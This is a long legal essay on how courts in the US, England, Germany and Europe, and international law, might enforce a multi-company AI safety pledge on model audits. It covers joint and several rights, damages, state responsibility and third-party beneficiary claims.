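Federal courts handle missing parties under Rule 19 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. According to the outline *Compulsory Joinder Analysis* (Gómez-Arostegui, 2025), a person should be in the case if the court cannot give complete relief without them. They should also be included if they claim an interest in the dispute and their absence could either harm that interest or leave a party facing double or conflicting obligations.

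The rule treats joint promisors and joint promisees differently. In *Greenleaf v. Safeway Trails, Inc.* (1944), the Second Circuit held that a claimant may sue some joint promisors without the others. A promisor who pays the whole debt can seek the other promisors' shares from them, but one who pays after losing to one promisee could be sued again by a promisee who wasn't part of the first case. A 1961 Ninth Circuit opinion on Justia accepted that this distinction had a sound basis.

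Sometimes the court cannot bring in the absent party. Federal courts can hear an ordinary contract case between Americans only if no claimant shares a state with any defendant. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia are all headquartered in California, while xAI's owner, SpaceX, is headquartered in Texas. SpaceX might be able to sue Google in federal court by itself, but if it had to bring in the other four Californian companies as fellow claimants, the court could not hear the case. Naming them as defendants would probably not help, because courts classify parties as claimants or defendants according to their real interests.

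The judge would then decide whether it was fair to go on without the absent companies. The factors include the harm to those companies, whether the judge could reduce it by shaping the judgment, and whether the claimant could sue elsewhere. SpaceX could sue in state court, so a federal judge who thought the right was joint would probably dismiss the case.

President Trump's signature could cause a worse problem if it made the United States a joint promisee. The government would then need to be part of the lawsuit, and nobody can bring it into court without its consent. In *Republic of the Philippines v. Pimentel* (2008), the Supreme Court ended a case over assets linked to the former president Ferdinand Marcos because the Philippines claimed them and was immune from suit. A company sued over a missed audit could make the same argument about the United States. The company could also ask the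 administration for a release. The signature therefore carries risks as well as benefits for the other signatories, and they would do better to argue that their rights are several.

### English, German and European rules

In English law too, joint promisees under an ordinary contract are "entitled collectively" to performance, according to LexisNexis' *Joint promisees*. Court rules require everyone who shares the right to be a party to the case unless a judge decides otherwise, and a claimant can name anyone unwilling to join as a defendant. Since 1926, a promise to several people in a deed, a formal document with special signing requirements, has also counted as a promise to each of them separately. An English lawyer could therefore avoid the need to involve every promisee by having the companies make their commitments in a deed.

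German law divides claims according to what the debtor owes, with no general preference for joint rights. Under the Civil Code, in the translation published by Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice, if the performance is divisible, as money is, each creditor is in case of doubt entitled only to an equal share (section 420). If it is indivisible, each creditor may sue alone, but only to demand performance for all of them (section 432). One creditor's actions generally don't affect the others, so a single creditor cannot forgive the debt on their behalf.

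The parties can instead agree that each creditor may claim everything (section 428). The debtor still has to pay only once and may choose which creditor to pay, even after one of them has sued. According to Williston's treatise, promisors under the old common law could owe a debt jointly and severally, but promisees could not hold a right that way.

The 2002 text of the *Principles of European Contract Law*, a model code by a group of European scholars, distinguishes solidary, separate and communal claims. Creditors with a solidary claim may each demand the whole performance, while creditors with separate claims may each demand only their own share. With a communal claim, any creditor may sue, but the debtor must perform to all of them. If one creditor refuses to accept the money, the debtor can deposit it with a third party.

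Meier's *Plurality of Creditors* (2012) explains why lawyers arrived at the communal claim. If each creditor could collect everything, the others would lose out when the one that collected went bankrupt or kept the money, as the Hutchenses did. If all the creditors had to sue together, one that refused could block the claim. The communal claim avoids both problems by letting each creditor sue for the benefit of all. Meier also notes that claims for damages are usually divided even when the original performance was not. In the missed-audit example, a German court could therefore let one signatory demand the audit for all five and let each signatory claim its own losses.

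### An example with $50 million

Six invented companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm and Fir, sign a contract in which each promises the others to have its models audited. A company that skips an audit must pay the other five $50 million in total. Fir skips one. Birch wants the money, but Cedar sells Fir a lot of computing power and would rather not collect it. An American court would enforce the sum only if it was a reasonable estimate of the likely loss and not a punishment, and this example assumes that it was.

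| Type of right | Who must sue | Who receives the money | Who can forgive the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint right (US, and broadly England) | All five, though in the US Birch can sue in all their names | Fir can pay any one of them, which must then share | Cedar can forgive all $50 million, unless that violates a duty to the others |
| Several right (US), separate claim (European Principles), German default for money | Each for its own $10 million | Each its own $10 million | Each its own $10 million |
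| Solidary claim (European Principles, German section 428) | Birch alone, for $50 million | Fir can pay any one of them, which must then share | Cedar normally cannot affect the others' claims |
| Communal claim (European Principles, German section 432) | Birch alone, on behalf of all five | All five together | Cedar cannot forgive the debt for the others |

Money is normally divisible, so in Germany Birch could rely on section 432 to claim the $50 million only if the contract or the circumstances required Fir to pay the five companies together. They might require this if the companies had agreed to spend the money on a shared testing laboratory.

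Under a solidary claim, Birch could spend a year suing Fir, and just before the judgment Fir could pay the whole $50 million to Cedar. Birch would then have to get its $10 million from Cedar. In many European countries Fir would have to pay whichever creditor had sued it, but Meier notes that neither German law nor the European Principles adopted that rule.

*Chapter 11* of the model rules for international contracts from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body in Rome, treats Cedar's leniency differently. If the claim is joint and several, the chapter's term for solidary, Cedar can forgive only its own share, and the others can still claim $40 million. The result is the same if Cedar settles with Fir for $6 million. Under the European Principles, Cedar's release does not affect the others, so Birch could still demand the full $50 million.

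One promise can also lead to several lawsuits. Under the UNIDROIT rules, if Birch sues alone and loses, Alder can try again, and then Dogwood. If Birch wins, the others can usually rely on its judgment, so Fir might have to win five times to be safe. This may be good if the aim is to make companies keep safety promises, but a company's lawyers would surely object before anyone signed.

UNIDROIT sets no default rule because its drafters found that business practice varied too much. It encourages parties to choose the type of claim in their contract. Banks that lend together often state in their contracts that each may enforce its rights separately. The Accord's signatories could have settled most of these questions with one sentence like that.

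### Margaret Gilbert on joint commitment

Courts have practical reasons for their rules, such as sparing a debtor from paying twice. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has asked the more basic question of what people owe one another simply because they have agreed to do something together. Her best-known example, from the 1990 essay "Walking Together", is two people out for a walk. If one speeds up and disappears round a corner without a word, the other has a right to complain, but would have no such right against a stranger who happened to be walking alongside.

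Gilbert argues that the two walkers are jointly committed. Each has openly shown that she is ready to commit herself together with the other, and both know this. This creates one commitment that belongs to both of them. Each owes it to the other to do her part and can demand that the other do hers. Neither can cancel the commitment alone unless they had an understanding that she could.

In a 1993 article, Gilbert argued that an everyday agreement is not an exchange of promises. If two people exchange promises, each has a separate obligation, and one person's failure does not by itself end the other's. In an agreement, the obligations arise at the same moment and depend on one another. This view differs from the usual legal argument that the Accord is a contract, in which Google makes its promise in return for Meta's.

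Under Gilbert's theory, any signatory to the Accord could demand the missing audit, but no single signatory could excuse the company from it. The closest legal match is the communal claim. The American joint right is a poor match despite its name, because one holder can usually give it up for everyone.

The philosopher Michael Bratman accepts that people who act together usually owe each other something, but he thinks ordinary morality can explain why. He draws on T. M. Scanlon's principle that if I deliberately assure you that I will do something, knowing that you want the assurance, I should do it unless you release me. On this view, joint commitment adds nothing to the obligation that the assurance creates.

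The disagreement is clearest when the agreement is a bad one. If a gunman forces someone to agree to drive him to the airport, Scanlon's principle creates no obligation, because the gunman had no right to extract the assurance. Gilbert thinks the driver does owe him the drive, in her sense of owing, though he may have far better reasons not to make it. Many people will find that hard to accept. She replies to accounts like Bratman's that a moral principle can show that an act is wrong, but it doesn't explain why a particular person has the standing to demand something different.

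On Bratman's view, it matters whether the companies that signed the Accord wanted one another's assurance. Jared Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" suggests that at least Anthropic did. But if every signatory was already paying for audits, as AI Central maintains, some may not have cared. On Gilbert's view, it would be enough that they had all openly shown they were ready to be committed. Here the word "should" is again a problem, because it leaves unclear whether they did.

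### What a rival signatory could claim

In the missed-audit example, the second signatory paid for its own audit and launched its model late. If its right to damages is several, as it probably is, it can sue alone and no other signatory can forgive its claim. It then has to prove a loss, which is difficult.

Contract damages normally put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose the second signatory spent $4 million on its audit, launched six weeks after its rival, and wants to recover the profits it lost in those six weeks. The Accord doesn't require an audit before release, so the rival could have kept its promise by launching when it did and having the audit done afterwards. The second signatory would still have lost the same sales, so it normally couldn't recover those profits.

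Even then, the amount would be hard to prove, because some customers might have preferred the rival's model anyway or gone to a third company. Courts require reasonable certainty about lost profits. In *Kenford Co. v. County of Erie* (1986), New York's highest court refused to award twenty years of expected profits from running a domed stadium that the county never built, because the figures were too speculative. A claim for six weeks of lost sales of an existing product would be much stronger, especially if the company could show that its subscriptions fell on the day its rival launched.

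A claimant that cannot prove its lost profits can instead ask for what it spent in reliance on the contract. The second signatory could therefore claim the $4 million it spent on its audit. The rival would answer that the second signatory owed the same audit to the other four signatories and would have paid for it anyway. The second signatory also still has the audit, which may be useful.

A third way to measure the claim is by what the rival gained from breaking its promise. Courts rarely award this, but the case for it is strongest when the breach is deliberate and profitable and leaves hardly any provable loss. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the Supreme Court made Nebraska pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses after Nebraska used more water than their agreement allowed from a river the states share with Colorado. It added $1.8 million because Nebraska had gained more than Kansas had lost.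 The states' agreement was also a federal law, which the Accord is not, so a company could not count on the same treatment.

If all this failed, an American court could still award nominal damages, often one dollar, for a breach that caused no provable loss. A public ruling that a leading AI company broke its safety pledge might be worth more to a rival than the money, but few companies would pay for years of litigation to get one. An agreed payment like Fir's $50 million would remove most of this difficulty, because the claimant would not have to prove its loss.

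The second signatory might prefer to respond by skipping its own next audit. A serious breach by one side usually lets the other stop performing, but the second signatory also made its promise to four companies that have done nothing wrong. It cannot audit its controls for those four but not for the fifth. If it skipped the audit, the four could sue it, so in practice it would have to go ahead.

In the second version of the example, the rival's model breaks into a hospital's computers. The second signatory may have a new kind of loss if frightened customers cancel their subscriptions to every company's models. It would have to show that the signatories could foresee this loss when they signed, which is easier because the Accord mentions customer and public confidence. It would also have to show that an audit would have prevented the attack, which is much harder. It could not recover the hospital's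 repair bill, because that is the hospital's loss.

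## How international law treats obligations owed to a whole group

Contract law compensates each promisee for its own loss, so a rival signatory would recover little if a company missed a promised audit. Governments faced the same difficulty long before AI companies did. A state that tortures its own citizens may be breaking a treaty with more than a hundred other states, yet the torture causes those states no loss. International lawyers have had to work out which states may complain and what each may ask for.

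The main text on obligations owed to a whole group is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The Commission published them with a long commentary full of examples (International Law Commission, 2007). The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts often treat them as a statement of existing law.

### Which states count as injured

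Article 42 reserves the fullest set of remedies for an "injured" state. A state is most clearly injured when another state breaches a duty owed to it individually. For example, the treaty on diplomatic relations requires a host government to protect foreign embassies. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, but a government that lets a mob into the French embassy has wronged France in particular.

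Other duties are collective obligations, which a state owes to a group of states or to all states. A breach does not automatically injure every member of the group. If a state dumps toxic waste in the open sea, it breaks a duty to all the parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but only those whose beaches or fisheries suffer are injured, because the breach "specially affects" them. The Commission set no minimum amount of harm, but to be specially affected, a state must be harmed more than the group in general.

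Some collective obligations work only if everyone keeps them. Under a disarmament treaty, each state gives up weapons because the others do, so if one secretly rearms, all the rest are less safe. Article 42 treats each of them as injured, even if none has suffered a measurable loss, because the breach radically changes their position. The Commission called these interdependent obligations and wanted to keep the category narrow. Filing a report late under a disarmament treaty is a breach, but it doesn't undermine the whole arrangement.

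### What the rest of the group may demand

Article 48 covers states that the breach has not injured. If the duty protects a group's collective interest, such as a region's environment or its people's human rights, any member of the group may hold the wrongdoer responsible. If a state owes the duty to the international community as a whole, any state in the world may do so. These states can act separately, unlike the holders of a joint right in American contract law. A settlement with an injured state doesn't normally end the matter for the others, because the wrongdoer still owes them the duty.

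An injured state can demand that the breach stop, ask for assurances that it won't happen again, and claim reparation, including money, for itself. An uninjured member can make the first two demands, but because it has no loss of its own, it can claim reparation only on behalf of the injured state or the people whom the duty protects. The Commission's example is the *Wimbledon*, a steamship that Germany refused to let through the Kiel Canal in 1921, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. France, whose national bore the loss, won damages. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration.

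An injured state may also take countermeasures: it may temporarily break one of its own obligations to the wrongdoer, such as one under a trade agreement, to press it to comply. It must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, and its response must be proportionate and must not involve force. If it is wrong about the breach, it may itself have acted unlawfully. The Commission left open whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures, because few had tried and the attempts were controversial.

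### From a power company to the Rohingya

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, was slow to accept that an uninjured state could sue. In 1966 it dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought over South Africa's rule, including apartheid, in what is now Namibia, holding that neither country had a legal right of its own at stake. The International Law Commission described Article 48 of its articles on state responsibility as a deliberate departure from that decision.

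The change began with the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). The case concerned a company founded in Toronto in 1911, whose subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's power when the Spanish Civil War broke out. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one, reasoning that Spain's actions had affected the rights of the company, which was Canadian, so any claim was for Canada to make.

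The judges added, though they did not need to, that some obligations are different because a state owes them to the international community as a whole, and all states have a legal interest in them. They gave the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples. The passage did not help Belgium, whose claim over the bankruptcy of a power company involved no such obligation, but lawyers have relied on it ever since.

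Belgium had more success in 2012, in a case about Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990. His opponents accused his government of large-scale torture and killings. After his overthrow he lived in Senegal, where victims filed complaints against him from 2000 onwards, but nobody put him on trial. Belgium, some of whose citizens were among the complainants, asked for his extradition and eventually sued Senegal. The Convention against Torture requires a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to submit the case to its prosecutors if it doesn't extradite him.

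Belgium argued that it had a special interest in its case against Senegal, but the International Court of Justice found no need to decide this, according to the official summary of the judgment, *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012). All parties to the Convention against Torture had a common interest in ensuring that torturers did not go unpunished, so any of them could sue. The Court ordered Senegal to submit the case of Hissène Habré, Chad's former president, to its prosecutors without further delay unless it extradited him.

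Judge Owada pointed out that, under this approach, Belgium could insist as an ordinary party that Senegal comply with the convention, but it couldn't insist that Senegal send Habré to Belgium. This limit made little difference in the end, because a month after the judgment Senegal agreed with the African Union to create a special court, which sentenced Habré to life imprisonment in 2016.

The Gambia had even less connection to the events in its case. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Two years later The Gambia, a small country in West Africa, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention. Myanmar objected that only an injured state could bring a case. It argued that Bangladesh was the natural claimant but had opted out of the convention's clause on taking disputes to court, and that letting uninjured states sue would multiply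 disputes.

In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2022), the International Court of Justice rejected, by fifteen votes to one, the objection that a state must show a special interest to sue. The judges held that every party to the convention has an interest in every other party's compliance, whatever the nationality of the victims. They reasoned that victims are often citizens of the state attacking them, so requiring a special interest would often leave no state able to sue.

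The Gambia won the case itself on 19 November 2026, when the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The Court also held that The Gambia could seek reparations for Rohingya victims, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). This is an important confirmation of the Commission's rule on such claims, which the Commission admitted in 2001 went somewhat beyond settled law. The judges set no sum, but Myanmar must report within two years on what it has done to restore the victims' position and propose compensation for whatever it has not restored, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026).

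Under a similar rule for the Accord, another signatory could demand reparation on behalf of the hospital in the missed-audit example. Contract law does not normally allow this.

### When a public declaration binds a state

Belgium and The Gambia won by relying on treaties. A state can also bind itself by announcing what it will do, as the International Court of Justice held that France had done in the *Nuclear Tests* cases.

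In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but in 1974 its new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and his ministers said publicly that after that summer's tests France would test only underground. In December the Court held by nine votes to six that these statements had legally bound France. Australia and New Zealand already had what they wanted, so the Court found nothing left to decide.

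France had received nothing in return for its promise, and no other state had to accept it. The lack of an exchange and the lack of acceptance are two of the main obstacles for a customer who wants to treat the Accord as a contract. The Court looked instead at whether France had intended to be bound, which it inferred from the words, the rank of the speakers and the circumstances. It also said that courts should read such statements narrowly because they limit a state's freedom. That narrowness mattered in 1995, when France announced new underground tests and New Zealand went back to the Court. The Court dismissed New Zealand's request because the 1974 case had been about tests in the atmosphere.

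The Commission later drew up general rules from cases like this one. Under the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), a public declaration can bind a state if:

- it shows that the state means to be bound;
- it comes from someone with the authority to bind the state, such as the president, prime minister or foreign minister;
- its terms are clear and specific.

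A state may make the declaration orally and address it to the whole world. The declaration creates no obligations for other states unless they clearly accept them. The state cannot revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms on revocation in the declaration, how far others relied on it and how much circumstances have changed.

A state's promise may not be legally binding, even if it is strongly worded. In 1975 Mali's president told a news agency that his government would accept a commission's ruling on its disputed border even if the line ran through the capital, Bamako. In 1986 the Court decided that this statement had not bound Mali, partly because Mali and its neighbour, now Burkina Faso, could have signed an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one.

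If these principles applied to companies, the Accord would do well on publicity and authority, since some of the companies' most senior executives signed it at the White House. It would probably fail on clarity because it uses the word "should". The promise about thresholds in the Seoul commitments is much more definite. The Mali case would also count against the Accord, as the six companies could easily have signed a contract. Trump could bind the United States by a public statement, but the Accord contains no promise by the United States.

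### A pause that one party breaks

Suppose six countries agree that for a year nobody on their territory will train an AI model above a certain size, and one of them secretly allows a larger training run. The other five gave up a year's progress because the rest were doing the same, and now they are behind. This closely resembles secret rearmament, so all five would count as injured, and each could demand that the run stop. They might also demand that the sixth country delete the model. In a comparable example from the Commission, one party to the Antarctic Treaty claims territory, and the others may insist that it annul the claim.

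The five could also resume training. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of an interdependent obligation lets each of the other parties suspend the treaty towards everyone, including those that have complied. The second signatory in the missed-audit example had no such right.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe shows why some duties need this rule and others don't. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, and in 2011 the United States stopped giving Russia the military data and inspections that the treaty required, but kept observing the treaty's limits on weapons. A country can withhold data from one party and keep sending it to the rest, but it can't limit its tanks towards some countries and not others. Likewise, an AI developer can't pause training towards some parties and not others.

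The right to resume may deter cheating, since a country that expects the others to start again has less to gain from a secret run. But if all five use it, the pause ends, so those who wanted it may prefer to insist that the sixth country comply. The five countries also need to be sure a violation occurred before they resume, because a country that resumed on a mistaken suspicion would itself be breaking the agreement. This is harder to establish than with a nuclear test, since a training run is easier to hide than an explosion.

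This rule fits the Accord's audits less well. A company can check its own controls even if a rival neglects to, though the checks may put it at a commercial disadvantage. Under the Articles, a missed audit looks more like a breach that any member of the group may complain about but that doesn't release the other members from their own promises. Anthropic's old commitment to pause development was closer to disarmament, since a company that pauses alone falls behind.

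### Why companies are outside these rules

The Articles cover only the responsibility of states, and the International Law Commission expressly left aside that of other bodies. The International Court of Justice also hears cases only between states, so neither Google nor a hospital could be a party there. A state is responsible for a private company's conduct only in limited circumstances, such as when it directed or controlled that conduct. If a company that signed the commitments skipped an audit, the United States would therefore not normally be in breach of an international obligation.

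Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration on AI in Britain in November 2023, and a smaller group issued the Seoul Declaration the following May, alongside the companies' commitments. The title "declaration" doesn't settle whether a document is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice treated the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia as an international agreement, because they recorded definite commitments. But governments did not draft the Bletchley and Seoul declarations as treaties. The two texts mostly set out shared concerns and plans to cooperate, with no limit on training that a country could break and no procedure for disputes.

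The Court can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, even when the case concerns a binding duty owed to the whole world. In 1995 the Court agreed with Portugal that the right of peoples to self-determination concerns all states. It still refused to rule on Portugal's complaint about East Timor, since that would have meant judging Indonesia, which had not consented. Belgium and The Gambia could sue because the treaties they relied on had clauses sending disputes to the Court.

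The United States withdrew its general consent to the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China doesn't accept that jurisdiction either. A treaty between them on pausing AI training would therefore need its own clause on disputes. Both countries joined the Genocide Convention, but China rejected the clause that allowed The Gambia to sue, and the United States required its specific consent to each case brought against it under that clause.

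## Users and others whom a pledge was meant to protect

No signatory of the Accord could seek reparation on behalf of a hospital, as The Gambia could for the Rohingya. Customers and the public, both of whom the Accord mentions, would have to bring their own claims. American law offers them two main routes. Contract law sometimes lets outsiders enforce a promise made for their benefit. Negligence law makes careless people pay for the harm they cause, whether or not they promised anything.

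### When an outsider can enforce a contract

US courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract, a rule they came to accept in the decades after *Lawrence v. Fox*. In the 1850s Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised Holly that he would pay it the next day to Lawrence, whom Holly owed the same amount. Fox never paid. He had promised Lawrence nothing, but Lawrence sued him, and a Buffalo jury awarded Lawrence the loan plus interest, $344.66 in all, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Lawrence v. Fox, 1859*. New York's highest court upheld the verdict.

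Most states now start from section 302 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which sets two conditions for an outsider to be an intended beneficiary. First, giving the outsider a right to the performance must carry out what the parties intended. Second, either the performance must pay a debt that the promisee owes the outsider, as in Lawrence's case, or the circumstances must show that the promisee meant the outsider to have the benefit. Ann's mother, whose roof the builder promised to mend, qualifies because Ann meant the work for her. An outsider who fails either condition is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue.

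A beneficiary's rights are no better than the promisee's, so a beneficiary cannot enforce a contract that is too vague for the promisee to enforce. The parties can also usually change or cancel the promise until the beneficiary has relied on it, sued on it or accepted it at their request. Both rules weaken a beneficiary's claim under the Accord, and an American court would probably find that the companies had no contract about audits. Such a claim is worth considering only if a court overlooks the word "should", or if the companies write a firmer pledge next time.

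California's version of the test matters most, since five of the six signatories have their headquarters there. In *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* (2019), the California Supreme Court considered a claim by Sharmalee Goonewardene, an employee of the travel company Altour. Altour paid ADP, a payroll firm, to calculate its employees' wages. Goonewardene alleged that she had not received all her overtime pay, and she sued ADP as well as Altour, arguing that their contract was partly for the employees' benefit.

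The judges unanimously rejected her claim against ADP. They held that an outsider who wants to enforce a contract must show that:

- the outsider would probably benefit from the contract;
- benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose of the parties, who did more than foresee the benefit;
- a lawsuit by the outsider would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

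Altour hired ADP to make its own payroll work easier, although its employees also benefit from accurate payroll. If every employee with a wage dispute could sue ADP as well as the employer, ADP would pass its legal costs on to employers, which neither company would have wanted. Even if the companies didn't think about such lawsuits when they made their contract, the judge must decide whether allowing them would help or hinder the contract's purpose.

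An AI company's customers would do better than Goonewardene on the question of purpose, because the Accord mentions customers and the public and describes the controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", in the text The Western Journal reproduced. A payroll contract has nothing comparable. But it is hard to believe that six companies signing a single page at the White House reasonably expected that any of their millions of customers could sue them over it.

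### A promise among football clubs

A dispute over American football shows how a court might treat that last point. The city of Oakland sued the National Football League and its 32 clubs over the Raiders' move to Las Vegas, alleging that they had ignored the league's own relocation policy. In *City of Oakland v. The Oakland Raiders* (2022), the California Court of Appeal described the policy's origins, which have a lot in common with the Accord's.

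In 1984 a federal appeals court held that the league's relocation rule exposed it to antitrust liability. Soon afterwards a senator introduced a bill to create an independent board that could block a move after weighing nine factors, including fan support and the club's good faith in negotiating with the city. That December the league's commissioner issued a policy requiring any club that wished to move to address the same nine factors. The judges thought the league was perhaps responding to the threat of losing control over these decisions. Congress passed none of the relocation bills. In 1996 the league and a national association of mayors drafted a joint statement that the league "should" decide on objective criteria that take account of fans, communities and taxpayers.

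The NFL's rival clubs agreed on a relocation policy that protected host cities, while Congress considered protecting them by law. The clubs' obligation was firmer than the AI companies', since a former commissioner had told the Senate that the clubs agreed by contract to follow the league's procedures. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, Oakland showed that it benefited from the policy and that benefiting host cities was one of the policy's purposes. The city still lost, because letting it enforce the policy would not have been consistent with the policy's objectives, according to the Daily Journal's *City of Oakland v. The Oakland Raiders*.

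The AI companies could make the same argument. A group that regulates itself to avoid outside control would hardly want to let outsiders control it through the courts. The Western Journal introduced the Accord as an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation".

St. Louis had more success with the same policy. After the Rams left for Los Angeles, the city sued in Missouri, claiming to be a beneficiary of the league's agreement with its clubs. A committee of six owners had not supported the move, and the owners approved it only on a second vote, according to *All-out Blitz*, an article from Villanova University. The Rams and the league settled in 2021 for $790 million. A settlement creates no legal rule, and St. Louis had other claims. But the outcome suggests that a well-funded claimant may get paid on a doubtful beneficiary claim if the defendants want to avoid a local jury.

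### Promises made to a government

American courts are stricter about letting third parties enforce a promise made to a government. In the 1920s, a water company had a contract with the city of Rensselaer, New York, to keep the city's fire hydrants at a certain pressure. After a fire destroyed a warehouse, its owner unsuccessfully sued the company, claiming that proper pressure would have stopped the fire in time.

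In 1928 a unanimous court dismissed the case, *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.*, in an opinion by Judge Benjamin Cardozo. He pointed out that nearly every sensible city contract is for the public's benefit. If that were enough to give someone a claim, a visitor who caught a cold in an unheated public building could sue the firm that had agreed to heat it. Cardozo required evidence that the water company had agreed to be liable to individual members of the public as well as to the city. He found none, and thought that liability would have been overwhelming compared with what the city paid.

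Section 313 of the Restatement now contains a similar rule. A company that promises a government to do something for the public is not liable to members of the public for losses that result if it fails, unless the contract provides for that liability. The other exception applies when the government is itself liable to the injured person and a direct claim against the company is consistent with the contract and the law authorizing it.

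The California Supreme Court's decision in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies, Inc.* shows how harsh this can be. In 1969 three companies agreed with the US Department of Labor to convert a disused jail in East Los Angeles into factories, and to train and employ 1,600 local people whom the government had certified as disadvantaged. The government paid them over $1.2 million. According to the complaint, Socoma provided 186 of its 650 jobs and wrongfully ended 139 of them, while Lady Fair, another of the companies, provided 90 of its 550 and wrongfully ended them all.

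The residents sued for their lost wages and training, and in 1974 they lost by four votes to three. The majority accepted that the government had meant to benefit them, but as a way to improve a whole neighbourhood, and wanting to help people does not by itself show an intention to let them sue. Under the contracts, disputes also went to a government official and there was a limit on what the companies would have to pay back, which suggested that the parties had not wanted residents to sue.

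The majority distinguished an earlier case in which twelve war veterans had bought houses that did not meet the specifications their builder had agreed with the government. The veterans won because the relevant law let the government make the builder compensate buyers. Property owners in Detroit won against Ford in 1934, after its tunnelling damaged their building. *Third-Party Beneficiaries of Government Contracts*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains that Ford had promised the city to pay for any damage to private property. If the Accord's signatories had promised to pay the repair costs of anyone whose computers their models entered, the hospital in the missed-audit example could make the same argument.

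The note criticizes the stricter rule mainly because the fear of unlimited liability applies just as well to private contracts. If a parts supplier delivers late to a manufacturer, every shop waiting for the finished goods loses money. Courts deal with that by asking what the parties wanted, and they could do the same for government contracts. This is a fair criticism, but abolishing the rule wouldn't help an AI company's customers much, because they would still have to show that the companies wanted them to be able to sue.

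Whether section 313 covers the Accord depends on who received the promises. If Trump's signature made the United States the promisee, the companies would rely on its stricter rule. A customer would answer that the companies made their promises to one another and the president only endorsed them. Section 313 covers only claims for losses, so a customer who instead asked a court to order an audit could argue that the ordinary test applies.

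### Suing on a contract when Congress has ruled out lawsuits

Some pledges repeat what a statute already requires. Drug companies that want the federal Medicaid programme to cover their products must sell to certain hospitals and clinics, mostly those serving poor patients, at or below a ceiling price. Each company accepts this in a standard agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services. Santa Clara County in California, which ran some of the clinics, claimed that nine companies were overcharging and sued them as a beneficiary of the agreements.

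The county lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Congress had given clinics no right to sue under the statute, and the agreements simply recited the statute's terms, so a suit to enforce an agreement was in effect a suit to enforce the statute. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for all eight justices who took part, also thought that thousands of separate lawsuits could produce conflicting rulings on a complicated pricing system. And if Congress had wanted clinics to sue, it would not have barred the department from revealing the companies' prices, which clinics needed to tell whether they had been overcharged.

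*Astra* doesn't directly defeat a claim on the Accord, since no federal statute requires the four layers of controls. But its reasoning about access to information still applies. Under the Accord, the auditors report to the company's own board and nobody has to publish anything, which makes it harder to argue that the signatories expected customers to check their compliance. If Congress turned the commitments into law and left enforcement to an agency, a customer suing on the old pledge would face the same obstacle as the county in *Astra*.

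The Court did not decide whether an agency may include in its contracts a right for outsiders to sue. A government that wanted users to be able to enforce a safety pledge could try including such a right, preferably one authorized by statute.

### Workers who relied on a supplier code

Since 1992 Walmart's contracts with its foreign suppliers have included a code of conduct on pay, hours, child labour and discrimination. Under the code, Walmart "will undertake affirmative measures", such as factory inspections, to monitor compliance. Workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Walmart in 2005. They alleged that only 8% of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, that factories coached workers on what to tell inspectors, and that inspectors were under pressure to write good reports.

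In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), the Ninth Circuit had to assume that the workers' allegations were true, and it still dismissed the case. The sentence about monitoring appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection" and set out consequences for a supplier that broke the code, but none for Walmart if it didn't inspect. The judges concluded that Walmart had kept a right to inspect but had never promised the suppliers that it would, so the workers had no such promise to enforce. The suppliers had promised Walmart that they would provide decent conditions, but that promise gave the workers no claim against Walmart.

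The case is discouraging for anyone relying on an audit pledge, because Walmart had used the word "will" and its code was part of a real contract. The Accord's wording is weaker and, like the code, it sets no consequences for a company that fails to audit. The Accord is more helpful in one respect, because Walmart could plausibly describe inspecting other firms' factories as a right it had reserved, while a company that pledges to have its own controls audited could always have hired an auditor and so reserves nothing. The audit clause therefore has hardly any purpose except publicity unless it is a promise.

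### England and Germany

English law was once much stricter than American law. In *Tweddle v Atkinson* (1861), the fathers of a bride and groom agreed to pay the groom money and wrote that he could sue for it. The bride's father died without paying, and the court held that the groom could not sue because he had taken no part in the agreement.

Parliament changed this with the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. An outsider may now enforce a term of a contract if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term "purports to confer a benefit" on them. The second ground fails if the contract, properly read, shows that the parties did not intend the outsider to enforce the term. The contract must also identify the outsider by name, as a member of a class or by description. The parties generally cannot take the right away without the outsider's consent once the outsider has told the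 promisor that they accept the term, or has relied on it in a way the promisor knew of or should have foreseen.

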